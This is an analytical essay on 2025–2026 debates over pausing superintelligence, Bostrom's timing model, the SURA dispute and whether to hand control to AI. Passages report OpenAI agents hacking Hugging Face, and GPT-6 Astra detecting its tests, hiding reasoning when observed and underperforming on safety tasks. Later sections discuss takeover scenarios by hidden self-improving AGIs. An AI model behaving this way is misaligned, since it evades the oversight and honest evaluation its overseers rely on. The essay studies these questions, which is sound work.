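The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who with Bengio pioneered the neural networks behind current AI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on keeping AI under human control. Several people from the alignment field also signed, according to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* by thezvi, who was one of them. Others were Nate Soares of MIRI, the safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Soares would have worded the statement differently but did not want to quarrel over small differences. The signatories range from Steve Bannon to Barack Obama's adviser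 Susan Rice, and the Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By July 2026, more than 71,000 people had signed.

The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, although Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he had personally invited the head of every American frontier company. In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They could sign that statement and keep building, but the new one would prohibit what several of the leading companies say they want to build.

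Tegmark also heard from someone at a leading company who would have signed if he had not feared for his career. An OpenAI employee who disagreed with the statement doubted that colleagues would suffer for signing it. This employee thought the statement was too vague to become a good law, because people have not agreed on what superintelligence is or how work on it differs from other AI work. The employee also expected a prohibition to drive development into secrecy. Another person, who had signed the 2023 statement, would happily have signed a version that asked only for scientific consensus, but did not trust polls or referendums with such a decision.

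### Recognising a consensus

Scientists are far from a consensus. Soares, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. If their views converged, a survey or an international panel could record it, but somebody would have to choose a threshold. For example, if 90% of researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the other 10% put it at 50%, most would agree that the risk is low, but the average estimate would be 5.9%. The minority may be wrong, or they may have noticed a flaw that the others missed.

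The survey's result also depends on whom it includes. Employees of AI companies know the strongest models best, but they have a financial interest in the answer, and most of them took the job because they already thought building was acceptable. The statement requires agreement that developers *will* build the system safely, so experts would have to assess a particular project, including its security and management, and not just whether somebody could build a safe superintelligence.

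The signatories disagree about how safe superintelligence has to be. At the launch, Bengio said that researchers must find out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". thezvi wants the risk to be very low but not zero, and doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. The two could therefore disagree about whether the same evidence is enough to lift the prohibition.

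### Recognising public consent

The institute published an American poll with the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark took this to mean that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which overstates the result because the 95% includes people with no opinion. The wording may also matter, since a summary quoted in the comments on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) uses "proven" where the announcement refers to scientific agreement, and proof is a stricter demand.

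The poll is reasonable evidence that the American public had not consented in 2025, but it is less helpful for recognising consent later. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and a superintelligence would affect everyone else too. A vote on a real project would also follow a long campaign. Kokotajlo remembers hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI", or people would be angry and not let it be built. If a trillion-dollar company then won 60% of a vote, it would be hard to tell how much of that support came from considered judgement and how much from advertising. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear both sides before they decide, would be less exposed to advertising, but billions of people would have to accept the decision of a few hundred.

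The statement does not specify who decides whether the conditions have been met. In practice, governments would probably decide, since a government that adopts a ban by law or treaty can usually lift it. But a government that feared losing a race could lift the ban before either condition was met.

Tegmark thinks these details can wait. He argues that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, replied that child labour is far easier to regulate. Tegmark's comparison is a good defence of starting a campaign with a vague demand, but it is less convincing as a defence of vague conditions for ending the prohibition, because whoever judges a vague condition can decide almost anything.

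### Whether to build as well as how

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained at the launch that nobody developing these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK". Companies have sometimes consulted the public on narrower questions. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project once convened about 1,000 Americans to help update the principles that Claude follows, but these people had no say in whether Anthropic should build more powerful successors.

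Amodei says that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. One critic answered that any such process would have to start by deciding whether to build the technology at all, and that Amodei has already made that choice for everyone else. In an interview with CBS, Amodei favoured some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments, but said it would take years. He also thinks that AI like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2027. If he is right about both, the public will get a say only when it is too late to refuse the technology. Wei Dai's complaint that the Singularity Institute never had people's consent applies here too.

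The person who objected to the statement's public buy-in condition pointed out that free speech, immigration and free markets have often been unpopular, and that the world would be much worse if societies had done only what most people wanted. That is a fair warning about majorities, but the case for asking the public first is much stronger when nobody can reverse the decision. Voters may be unable to undo a superintelligence, whereas they can change an immigration law that turns out badly.

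### A bar that nobody may reach

One of thezvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. Russell had described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Tegmark compares it to the rule that a company may not sell a medicine until it passes clinical trials. But regulators approve medicines without polling the public, so the comparison supports only the scientific condition. A patient can refuse a medicine, whereas nobody could refuse to live in a world with a superintelligence, and that is the best reason for also requiring public support.

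Some supporters of a ban also argue that if people never become confident enough to lift it, the safety problem was probably too hard to justify the risk. This is a good argument if people's doubts are about the technology. But if 95% of scientists were satisfied that it was safe and a frightened public still said no, the ban might keep people from enormous benefits for no good reason.

Ball worried instead that existing research could not continue under a ban that lasts until someone shows the technology is safe. Researchers may need very capable systems to learn whether such systems are safe, as Anthropic has argued since 2023. Ball would have kept quiet if the statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. thezvi reads the statement more narrowly, as letting developers go on making ordinary AI and requiring them to stop only at a step with a substantial chance of directly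 producing superintelligence. That leaves plenty of room for research, provided someone can recognise that step beforehand.

### Who would enforce it

Ball also argued that without global coordination someone will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, and that a global body strong enough to prevent this would be a terrible thing to create. The blogger Scott Alexander questioned whether enforcement required such a body, and whether even that would be worse than doing nothing. Others pointed out that governments often ban unsafe technologies without centralising power, and that biologists agreed to a moratorium on some genetic experiments in the 1970s without any law. AI companies would probably need more supervision than those biologists, who were not competing for a trillion-dollar market.

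Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes the risks of an international prohibition. Strict enforcement may make the prohibition permanent and give the enforcers totalitarian powers. If enforcement is loose, the work will continue in secret or in the least cooperative states. An exemption for national security would move development into the military, where there is less democratic oversight. Bostrom thinks that permitting AGI once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that it would be hard to write sensible criteria precisely enough. The statement's conditions are also hard to define precisely. The dangers of a prohibition are plausible, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are, so they do not show that a prohibition would be worse than a race.

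### Bostrom's break-even risk

Most of Bostrom's paper is about how much risk to accept and how long to wait. He compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. After a successful launch, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

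(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below 97.1%. Most of this comes from the 1,400. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33.3%.

Bostrom then lets people delay the launch while research makes it safer, though some die during the wait. In his model, 2.5% of people die each year, the constant rate that gives an average of 40 remaining years of life. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Waiting a year lowers it by 5 percentage points and adds deaths equal to only about 1.25% of people, because half of the 2.5% who die that year would have died in an immediate launch anyway. At a risk of 19%, another year lowers the risk by about 1.9 points but adds deaths equal to about 2.0% of people, so people should stop waiting.

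If *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and the risk falls at a continuous rate *r*, Bostrom's formula implies launching once the risk is down to

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

The delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column follows from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Delay if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Risk at which to stop waiting |
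|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

A long delay is unnecessary when safety research progresses quickly, and often pointless when it progresses very slowly. The last column is the most relevant to the statement. If safety research is slow enough, the best choice in the model is to launch with a 69% chance of killing everyone, and there would be no scientific consensus that such a launch was safe.

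Bostrom says his refinements do not overturn the basic pattern, which is true when safety improves quickly. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, the best delay is between 3.2 and 3.9 years in all of his first four versions of the model. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. Discounting the future by 3% a year changes that to a 29-year wait. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again. Once Bostrom allows for people valuing extra years less when they already have many, the best wait is 4.4 years. The model is therefore most useful to someone who already knows that safety research will go well.

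In a later version, safety improves fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system. Bostrom concludes that it is often best for developers to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. This conflicts with the statement, which would prohibit development as well as deployment. His approach also requires a developer who can keep a dangerous system secure and will wait while rivals catch up. Bostrom says leading developers are only a few months ahead.

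### The people it leaves out

The calculation counts only people who are alive now. Suppose waiting 50 years would reduce the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. On Bostrom's figures, people today can expect another 1,120 years if the launch is immediate and about 390 if it is delayed, because most of them would die before it. But if humanity could last for millions of years after a successful launch, the lower risk of extinction is worth far more than the 50 years lost, even to someone who gives future people much less weight than present ones. Bostrom made this argument in 2003, showing that very long delays could be justified if they reduced existential risk. In the new paper, he leaves that perspective for future work and says the paper does not support any particular policy by itself.

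Häggström, who read the paper as mostly favouring a rush, called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Other readers objected that ordinary people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he was not defending the view as correct, only examining one part of what might be a more complex morality. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic said the view obviously should not be the basis for society's decisions. Bostrom answered that voters and governments usually decide on a still narrower basis, since they care little even about foreigners alive today. That may describe governments accurately, but it is a poor reason to copy them when human extinction is at stake.

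Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected share of people killed. On that reading, the simplest model would justify a launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he had never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable, and that the simple model ignores how gains and losses are distributed. His reply is fair, but it means that the paper's most striking number can't be used to decide how much risk to accept.

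An average also cannot show that people have agreed to the gamble. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He also finds that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable. A public vote would have to settle the conflict of interest between these groups, even if everyone agreed on the level of risk.

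### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this rattled even Altman. The letter warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that society "may need the option to buy time". It asks the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier".

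The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. In an early count that thezvi reproduces, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Ball, by then at OpenAI, also endorsed it and said it would be negligent not to have a plan for slowing down.

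The letter's condition is much weaker than the statement's. The statement would forbid superintelligence until scientists and the public approve, whereas the letter lets development continue until somebody decides to use tools for slowing it, which do not yet exist. The letter doesn't specify what level of danger should trigger a slowdown or what test should end one, and it doesn't require public approval. People who expect never to need a slowdown could sign it, so the 1,324 signatures can't all be counted as support for a pause. The tools would still be useful to supporters of a prohibition, who also need a way to check that nobody is cheating.

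Soares called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but thought it played down the danger. He wrote that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. thezvi agreed that some of the wording was too soft, but thought fewer senior people would have signed a blunter letter. Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI signatories, was blunter himself, describing a "deadly race" in which nobody is willing to stop alone, so that survival depends on everyone slowing down together.

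## Whether safety-minded builders should stop while others continue

Some people who share Gao's fears think a careful company should stop even if nobody joins it. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) named this view "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA) and argued against it. The dispute that followed was still going on in December.

Alexander describes SURA as three demands. A company that takes the alignment problem seriously must stop, even if it expects the race to go on without it. Its worried employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors. A worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on its own, so the United States should do this even if it expects China to keep racing. Alexander objects that SURA includes no plan for what happens if the race continues.

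### Two plans and the trade-off between them

Alexander sorts strategies into two groups, using labels adapted from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Plan A is a global pause, which he hopes would last for decades. People would use the time for alignment research, for raising human intelligence, or for making the pause strong enough to last indefinitely.

Plan C is for a world that fails to agree on a pause. The careful companies stay as far ahead as they can. When they are close to building superintelligence, they pause together and "burn the lead" on alignment research for as long as they stay ahead of the nearest careless company, perhaps two months or six. They wait until then because the most advanced systems are the most useful for this research. Just before the careless company overtakes them, they release a superintelligence they hope is aligned. Alexander calls the plan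 dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for that situation.

He prefers Plan A and wants people to work for it. But he thinks it will probably fail, so many of the remaining good outcomes depend on Plan C. If the careful companies have stopped and their worried employees have left, nobody at the front will have a lead to use up for safety, or want to use it that way. He accuses SURA's supporters of giving up Plan C for a tiny increase in the chance of a pause, or no increase at all.

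How much safety-minded builders should give up to make a global pause more likely depends on how well things would go without one. The table uses invented numbers, with a 10% chance of a pause and a 95% chance that things go well if one happens. The first column gives the chance that things go well without a pause, and the last column shows how far that chance could fall before the loss outweighed a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of a pause.

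| Chance of a good outcome without a pause | Share of good outcomes that come without a pause | Largest fall worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 0.84 points |
| 60% | 85% | 0.39 points |
| 90% | 90% | 0.06 points |

Even in the first row, most good outcomes come without a pause, because a pause is unlikely. A pessimist can therefore agree with Alexander about where the remaining hope lies and still be willing to give up more than ten times as much of Plan C as an optimist would.

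Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger earlier sections call thezvi, replied to the essay two days later. He agrees with what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that Plan C is important. He also agrees that SURA would hurt Plan C if everyone followed it, but he denies that every step toward SURA does. He thinks raising awareness and persuading companies of the danger help both plans, though not equally, and he expects reasonable forms of SURA to improve Plan C's chances too. He thinks the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but that this doesn't mean every person or group should.

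Zvi and Alexander both want a global pause and a fallback. This part of their disagreement is factual and concerns what effect one more resignation or public demand to stop would have.

### Whether a short lead would be enough

Alexander belongs in the table's last row if the careful companies do their part well. He told Oliver Habryka, in an exchange that Zvi reproduces, that a really good version of the plan has a better than 90% chance of working. He started from his overall estimate of a 25% chance of doom. Because a well-executed plan would be much better than what he expects, he cut the 25% by a little more than half. Someone who starts at a 90% chance of doom can't reach the same conclusion this way, since halving it leaves 45%.

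Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months, and Amodei and CA23 expect shorter leads than that. Two careful companies could share a lead over a third, but they would first have to agree to stop together, and the consumers' antitrust suit shows the legal risk of such an agreement.

Plan C also requires a company to give up its lead willingly. Alexander wants companies to be ready to give up leads such as two months. Under Anthropic's current policy, the company commits to a pause only if it is far ahead, which may not cover a lead of that size.

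Zvi agrees with Alexander about what success would look like. Researchers would string together ordinary fixes that hold long enough for AI systems to take over the alignment research, and with luck the systems' good behaviour would then reinforce itself. He thinks this might work but could also fail, because the method may be unsound, the companies may carry it out badly, or people may use even aligned systems in ways that end in disaster. He strongly rejects Alexander's suggestion that models inherit virtue by learning to imitate people. Anyone convinced by that suggestion will worry less about a short deadline, because the researchers would only have to preserve good values the model already has.

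He was gloomier in *The Curve Bends You*, his report on a conference of AI researchers and policy people. He called handing alignment to AI close to the worst possible plan, because a small mistake grows as each system builds on the last one's work. He reported that the laboratories were terrified that they were moving too fast to keep even their current models well behaved, which is the plan's first step. A result from November also raises doubts about Plan C. Zvi reported in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks. A later model may do better, but a company that pauses for two months has to rely on its current one.

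After METR reported how much AI was speeding up AI research, Zvi quotes Paul Christiano, who defined intent alignment, as saying there was a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Christiano then warned on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November that AI able to do all remote work, or even to overthrow governments, might arrive within a year, according to Zvi in *AI #195*. Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now has AI rapidly improving itself in 2027. Zvi takes these warnings seriously but thinks people have shortened their timelines too much, and wants them to prepare for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

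A deadline that close strengthens the arguments on both sides. Governments have rarely negotiated and verified a major treaty in a year, which makes Plan A less likely and a fallback more valuable. But researchers would also have only months to solve a problem they have failed to solve in two decades, so the fallback is less likely to work. Whether a careful company should stop then depends on whether the deadline reduces the chance of Plan A more than it reduces the chance that the fallback works.

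### Who would fill the gap

A company that stops does less good if others quickly take its place. OpenAI and Google are only a few points behind Anthropic on the general indexes discussed earlier, so they could probably replace most of its contribution to the frontier within months. This replaceability argument is the main factual support for Alexander's view that a unilateral stop would achieve little.

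Whether to stop also depends on how careful the remaining companies are. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell it was being tested in about half of its safety tests. It wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

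Supporters of Anthropic will see this as a reason for it to stay at the front, but it was already there when OpenAI made that decision, and its example did not prevent the release. If Anthropic left, OpenAI might become less careful, or it might hurry less with one fewer competitor to beat. In the race model described in the first section, fewer teams usually means more precautions. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger for these two companies.

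For an individual employee, replaceability is a weaker argument for staying than it first appears. If a capable engineer's employer could hire someone equally good next month, her quitting would barely slow the company down, but her staying would also barely help it keep its lead, so she would contribute almost nothing to Plan C. Replaceability can excuse her for staying, but she has a reason to stay only if she is hard to replace, perhaps because she does alignment work that few people can do, or because she would argue for giving up the lead when most of her colleagues wanted to launch.

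Robert O'Callahan worked at Google on a new generation of chips that would make AI much faster and cheaper. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi quotes him as saying he resigned because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Google may well have replaced him, but Alexander's plan gave him little reason to stay unless the chips would have lengthened a careful company's lead.

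The number of people leaving matters too. A company as large as Anthropic can lose one researcher without much trouble, but that researcher's resignation may make international news. The hundredth resignation would attract less attention, and by then the company might be short of people who would object to a dangerous launch. Both Zvi and Alexander could therefore be right, Zvi about the next few resignations and Alexander about a general exodus.

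### Carlsmith's decision and Coxon's

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, and the researcher Jacob Coxon left it in September 2026. Both thought that AI could kill everyone.

Carlsmith judged that the good he could do inside the company would outweigh the harm of helping it speed up the race. Alexander's fallback depends on people like Carlsmith still being inside the company at the critical moment.

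Coxon stopped helping and warned the public, as SURA asks employees to do, and his post about it spread very widely. According to Zvi, he later pledged to donate his equity. This makes his warning more credible, because it is hard to suspect a financial motive in someone who gives the money away. Colleagues who stayed may be just as sincere, but their shares make that harder for an outsider to judge.

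Both decisions may have been reasonable when they were made. In November 2025, few lawmakers were paying attention, and one more resignation might have gone almost unnoticed. By the following September, the summer's hacking incidents had made an insider's warning easier to believe and had given Anthropic's employees more to object to. Carlsmith could stay for the reasons he joined only if those reasons still held after the incidents.

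### What the resignations achieved

Alexander argues that SURA harms even the chances of a global pause. Zvi thinks this is false for the next step anyone might take, and that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. He says public concern grew after the Hugging Face attack and reached a tipping point with Coxon's resignation.

The pollster David Shor, whom Zvi quotes, found that the importance voters attached to AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. He also found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Even after the rise, AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime. Another national poll found that nearly 8 in 10 Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development.

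Politicians noticed too. Nate Soares of MIRI, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, had planned to meet one member of Congress, but about six came through the room, asking how much time was left and what they should do. Soares and Yudkowsky's book had already convinced one congressman, Greg Casar, of the danger.

Coxon doesn't deserve all the credit for this, because the reports on the Hugging Face attack came out shortly before he resigned and Amodei published his call for a slower pace shortly afterwards. Still, there is little sign that Coxon's resignation made a pause less likely. A pause would take more than attention, and in *The Curve Bends You* Zvi complained that the government was still getting in the way of even a modest slowdown.

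Resigning also lets people speak freely. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published interviews with current and former laboratory employees about the risk of extinction. Zvi says such interviews tend to be with former employees because companies, especially Anthropic, discourage current ones from discussing the subject, mostly through social pressure. Anyone whose main contribution would be a public warning therefore has a reason to quit. But the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" spoke up without leaving, although their letter was much milder than what Soares or Coxon said.

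### Whether building is wrong in itself

Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. A researcher might know that resigning would raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, because a more reckless person would take her job. On a strict view of duty, she must resign anyway, since nobody may help build something that might kill everyone. Someone who judges actions only by their results would tell her to stay.

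Zvi is between these positions. He says he is not a deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results), but that building superintelligence under present conditions seems "rather deontologically evil". He allows that a person might have to do it anyway after weighing the harms and benefits, but objects to pretending it is innocent. He fully rejects the excuse that if one person doesn't do an evil thing, someone else will.

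Zvi's duty therefore puts the burden of proof on people who build, who need a very good reason to do so, whereas Alexander asks supporters of stopping to show how it would help. Zvi's standard would still let the researcher in the example stay if the evidence for that one percentage point were strong enough. In practice she would have only a rough guess, made by someone with a salary at stake, and Zvi's burden of proof is a sensible protection against such guesses.

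Alexander also compared working on frontier AI with using it, since customers support the same companies. Zvi was appalled by the comparison. One subscriber adds almost nothing to a company's progress, while a good researcher may add a lot. The comparison shows that a duty never to contribute would be too broad, but Zvi wasn't defending such a duty.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected on different grounds, using a distinction from Alexander's earlier writing. Symmetric weapons, such as violence, work equally well for good and bad people, while asymmetric ones, such as logical argument, work better for people who are right. Buterin added a rule he also learned partly from Alexander, which is to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

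Racing ahead breaks this rule because a Chinese laboratory that sincerely considers American companies reckless could also adopt Plan C, and the two would then race each other. Vitalik thinks the plan is gentler in tone than an openly nationalistic call for America to win, but basically the same in practice. He also believes that AI thinkers around San Francisco once sought a broad coalition and now rely on a small group of allies. He has only medium confidence in all of this.

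Alexander replied that he does favour bargains that benefit everyone. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that his first choice is still a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree. Pace, who finds his position deeply distasteful, says that Alexander also offered analogies to supporting the lesser of two evil companies in a race to extinction.

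The reply answers the charge that Alexander wants one side to dominate, but it doesn't fully answer the point about racing. Plan C works best if the careful companies extend their lead now, before anyone knows whether a bargain is possible. Their competitors then have good reason to doubt an offer to slow down, because it comes from companies that are speeding up.

Asking builders to say publicly that they would join a pause can help separate sincere supporters of Plan C from people who simply want to win. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes some builders as motivated by status, who then persuade themselves that they must reach superintelligence first because they will be the safest. When asked to do something for the alternative, such as signing the Statement on Superintelligence, they find a reason not to. The post adds that sincere builders often belong to the same communities and pick up the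 same reluctance. Refusing to sign one statement proves little, since its wording may be bad, but someone who builds only because a pause is unlikely should be glad to say they would join one. Hassabis said in Davos that he would, and Zvi wants the same clear answer from Amodei.

### Stopping for a trial period

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander argued against too weak a version of the unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause that one company starts alone and ends if it doesn't lead others to pause. The company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It keeps its researchers and moves them to alignment or to improving existing products.

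The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone. It would then work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition and make it compatible with what they do. If they didn't join, it would resume training. It would lose some of its lead, but the extra alignment research would partly make up for that.

Alexander might prefer a company to promise that it will pause if its competitors do. Irving answers that such a promise isn't necessarily easier to get. To keep it, a company must act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they would respond, which companies seldom do. OpenAI's promise to assist a better project had a similar weakness, because no one could show that its condition had been met. A company that has already stopped gives its competitors something definite to respond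 to.

Irving's proposal removes much of Alexander's objection, since the careful company keeps its staff and can return to the race. But the proposal also loses some of SURA's moral force, because someone who thinks it is wrong to build a technology that might kill everyone will not think it becomes right after three months just because Google kept going.

A country that stops can also try to stop its rivals. Zvi quotes Habryka saying that a government should be willing to risk war if a foreign laboratory is working towards superintelligence. Alexander replied that this would matter only in the small fraction of cases where the American government takes alignment very seriously and China does not. Habryka's approach might stop a rival, but it risks war, which a company's decision to stop does not.

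Katja Grace, who has long studied AI risk, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that people around her worry too much about stopping AI development by mistake. She thinks too much regulation would do far less harm than too little, and that a society that stopped would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting. She compares the worriers to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. This answers fears of a permanent global ban well, but a company that stops alone faces the opposite risk, that its competitors will finish building advanced AI while it waits.

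That risk depends on how long the company waits and whether others join it. OpenAI remained a leading developer after its 11-day pause in September, which suggests that a company can try a short pause without falling far behind. But OpenAI stopped to repair its own systems, not to see whether Anthropic and Google would follow, so its pause is little evidence of whether other companies would join Irving's version.

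## Whether an aligned superintelligence should be given control

Careful companies stay in the race because they hope to be the ones who align a superintelligence. If one of them succeeds, and everybody has good reason to believe it has, the company must still decide whom the system answers to. People who agree that the system is aligned may object to whatever the company chooses.

Suppose a country is considering a dam that would supply water to 50 million people and flood the homes of 200,000. If a superintelligence obeys its owners, they can have the dam built regardless of what anyone else wants. If it acts on its own good values, it may choose more wisely than any parliament, but the 200,000 cannot vote it out. A system bound by a public vote would give them some say. However, it would probably also design the dam, predict the flood and explain both to the voters, so it could influence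 the result. The vote would also take months, and a rival country whose system needed no vote might get ahead.

An obedient system is especially dangerous in the hands of a government. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, since soldiers could refuse orders and taxpayers had to earn the money that funded the army. Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that AI could end this dependence. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, software could replace officials, and the state could draw its revenue from data centres. Ball now leads a team at OpenAI that studies such questions, though the essay gives only his own views.

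### Obedient systems in many hands

Spreading power among many owners brings a different danger, which Seth Herd describes in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). He expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because obedience seems easier to build than good values, and because the people who run AGI projects tend to like power and to prefer their own values to everyone else's. The first group could try to use its system for a pivotal act, but if progress is fairly gradual, the system will be too weak to do this cleanly. It would have to sabotage other projects through their software and then watch for new ones. The attempt might fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge may not dare to try.

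More and more owners would then have AGIs capable of recursive self-improvement. An owner could order its system to hide, build factories underground or far from Earth, improve itself there and attack once it was likely to win. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because whoever strikes first probably wins. He thinks decent people would hesitate longest before giving such an order, so the worst owners would tend to end up in control of the future.

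The risk of an attack rises sharply with the number of owners. If each has an independent 1% chance of attacking in any year, the chance of at least one attack within ten years is 39% with five owners and 99% with fifty. These figures are invented, but they fit Herd's view that people might survive a handful of such systems under a few governments, though not indefinitely. He notes that the world has so far survived nuclear weapons with only nine states holding them.

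One commenter thought Herd's argument contradicted itself. Herd had called pivotal acts difficult, but a first attack that wins is a pivotal act, because it must also stop anyone from building a rival system. Herd answered that a pivotal act can succeed and still be very bloody, and that the wrong person may carry it out. That is a fair answer, but his scenario still requires an attacker to secretly become stronger than all the defenders combined. Many owners might coexist if inspectors could reliably find hidden factories, or if defence took far fewer resources than attack.

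After the discussion, Herd thought the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread, even at considerable risk. He hoped talking with a superhuman AGI would make them see the danger. They would declare a worldwide moratorium on AGI, share the benefits of their own system and use it to enforce the ban. Then they would have it solve value alignment and launch a sovereign AI before someone ruthless took over.

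Herd's solution to the dangers of obedience would therefore put an AI in charge. Another commenter objected that nobody could undo this if the AI's values turned out to be wrong. The commenter added that even a superintelligence with good values would probably have unforeseeable side effects, much as nobody expected the industrial revolution to change the climate. The commenter was more hopeful about an obedient system instructed by something like a United Nations commission.

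### The report about Anthropic

Herd's last step is a handover, which gives AI systems final authority over decisions that people now make collectively. AI companies quarreled publicly over handover in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios story *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision* a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems.

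This claim comes from unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. Mills also reported that executives at Anthropic's competitors were attacking the idea. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often called for human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

The public evidence about Anthropic's views is mixed. Litigation revealed an old Anthropic slide that described the company's vision for a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Somebody there once thought in these terms, but the slide gives little indication of how many people there do now. In a February interview, Amodei said of life-and-death decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also imagined AI systems leading research teams and giving people orders, and an economy in which AI systems reward people for whatever the systems think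 makes sense. But Mills also quotes him as saying there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Since ancient Greece, he wrote, defenders of autocracy have claimed that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency. He applies the same argument to government by AI.

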